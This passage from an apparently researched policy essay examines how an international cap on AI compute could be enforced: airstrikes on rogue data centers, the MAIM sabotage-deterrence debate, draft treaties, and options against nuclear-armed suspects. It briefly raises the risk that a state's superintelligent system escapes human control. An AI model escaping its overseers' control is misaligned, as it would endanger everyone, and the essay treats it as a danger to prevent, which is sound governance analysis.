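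The most drastic response is an air attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a moratorium on advanced AI and wrote in Time magazine that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Al Kibar is the closest precedent. It was a single visible building, Israel destroyed it before the reactor began operating, and Syria never replaced it.

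A strike while workers were still installing the chips might have a result similar to the one at Al Kibar. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3 billion, and other governments could block their replacement. The attacker would also avoid the radioactive release that Israel feared. An attack on the power supply alone would kill fewer people, but the owner could repair the supply and use the same chips again.

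An attack after a successful training run would still prevent the next run and leave fewer chips for using the model. But it would not remove the model, and it would probably destroy the best evidence of what the site had done. Inspectors in Syria could work from uranium particles and buried pipes after the bombing, but the records at a bombed data center might burn, and its owner could deny that a model had ever existed. A government that expected the model to have been copied elsewhere would usually learn more from a shutdown and an inspection than from an attack.

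Owners could also make an attack harder. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Delaney thinks a determined state might still put some in hardened sites or spread the training over several places, though this would take more money and time. Iran accepted similar expense and delay when it built Fordow inside a mountain.

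### Can the threat of sabotage deter a violation?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued for deterrence by sabotage in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They were writing about a race, with no compute cap in force, to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

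Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that countries would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it was finished. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals or disable their nuclear weapons, and the rivals could not rely on its promises. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Since data centers are easy to find and damage, each side should expect sabotage and hold back. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to make the threat more predictable by discussing what would provoke sabotage, starting with small attacks, and allowing some inspection.

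Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotaging an AI project is most like American action against Iran's nuclear program, not the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government would sabotage a project because it was dangerous, whether or not anyone had attacked first. Fordow's history gives their argument mixed support. The United States badly damaged the plant in 2025, but years of threats had not kept Iran from building it, and Iran says it put the plant underground because of those threats. After the attack, inspectors lost sight of the enriched uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja answer a similar objection by noting that a rival who hardens its sites uses resources it could have spent on research and shows others that it intends to continue.

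The critics doubt that the threat would work. *Refining MAIM* sets out seven conditions for deterrence:

- The target cannot take the dangerous step without crossing a red line.
- Others can see when the target crosses it.
- They can explain clearly where it is.
- They are able to carry out their threat.
- They are willing to do so.
- The threatened cost is greater than what the target hopes to gain.
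- The target's leaders take costs and benefits into account.

In an open race, the first three already pose problems. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, but developers could approach that line gradually, and outsiders might notice too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts have the last stage taking months to years, and that vague threats can also deter. The United States, for example, has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response.

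A compute cap would resolve much of this objection. *Refining MAIM* itself recommends red lines based on chip factories or large concentrations of chips. An undeclared site with 100,000 H100s would be a clear violation, and governments could say so in advance. The threat would be weaker against small sites that nobody can find.

The cap would do less for the remaining conditions. Sabotage may only delay a project, and leaders who expect to dominate the world might accept a delay. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still slow a state down and steer it away from the riskiest methods. The objection is also too strong, because a state that continues risks losing its chips and getting into a war. But it is partly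 right, because a state that thinks it will probably not be caught has little to lose by trying.

Delaney has estimated how likely the whole mechanism is to work, using the example of an American project that China wants to stop:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays the American project by at least six months | 60% |
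| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These are one analyst's judgments about a race without a treaty. If both countries had signed a compute cap, a violation would give China a clearer reason to act and the United States a more respectable reason to back down. But a state that had already decided to cheat might be less willing to back down than one in an open race.

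*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires leaders on both sides to believe that continuing their projects would bring sabotage or war, and that it would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods would make projects easier to hide. The authors could not determine whether deterrence or an open race carried the greater risk of nuclear war.

Other strategists would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This preparation would be useful if a hidden site had already trained its model and it was too late to prevent the violation.

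### What draft agreements would do

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft. Its preamble says that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident it can control it. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft covers verification in much more detail and describes a series of responses. Governments would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could also refuse visas. If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence.

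The same measures would apply to countries that had not joined, which would also face controls on their purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because a halt by some countries would only give the others time to catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Starting with mild measures suits a violation that develops slowly. But if a site could finish a forbidden run in three days, the run might end while sanctions were still under discussion. The draft tries to gain time by keeping large numbers of chips in monitored buildings, so that a violator has few to work with. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and closing the factories that make them, which they think could force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry. They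 decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

The drafts contain less about who decides when to act. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to later research. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, especially if the devices that monitor chips can also shut them down. This would protect a country from a rival that wanted to switch off its data centers on a false charge. It would also slow the response, and any party whose approval was required could block action against itself or an ally.

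Requiring less approval for milder steps could reduce this conflict. A credible report could automatically trigger a short shutdown and an inspection, while sanctions would need a vote and the use of force would need much wider agreement. The rule should also set deadlines, since the IAEA's Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for more than a year.

### If the suspect has nuclear weapons

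Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons when its site was bombed. The United States and China, which are among the countries best able to build a large hidden data center, both have them. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so the council could not impose sanctions on either for breaking a compute cap.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of why nuclear-armed states hesitate to strike each other. In the model, a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize has a value of at least

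V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth about 12. If the chance is 10 percent, it must be worth 910.

An attack on a data center would leave the enemy's nuclear weapons untouched, so the attacker would depend entirely on the enemy's restraint, which is a strong reason not to attack. But the model also gives a reason a government might be tempted. Waiting lets a country survive a nuclear standoff, but in an AI race, its rival may meanwhile gain complete dominance or lose control of the system, and the country would then have no way to strike back.

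The attacked country might also have promised in advance to retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. This would help protect lawful data centers, but if the United States joined a compute cap, it would have to say whether the promise also covered a site that broke the agreement. If a country promised to defend every data center on its territory, enforcing the agreement against it would be very dangerous.

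If the suspect has nuclear weapons, the accuser can realistically make a private demand, inspect the site under rules both sides accepted beforehand, deny the suspect chips where other countries control the supply, or threaten to suspend its own limits. That threat is familiar in arms control and needs no foreign approval. It is believable because the accuser could act on it quickly, but carrying it out would restart the race that the cap was meant to stop. The accuser could reduce that danger by suspending its limits in steps and offering to restore them once the site was under inspection.

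Cyberattacks might follow if these measures failed. Delaney notes that states already use them against each other, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. He also suggests building data centers in remote places, away from military bases and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war. A compute cap could make a remote location a condition for registering a new site, though a state that meant to cheat would not register its site.
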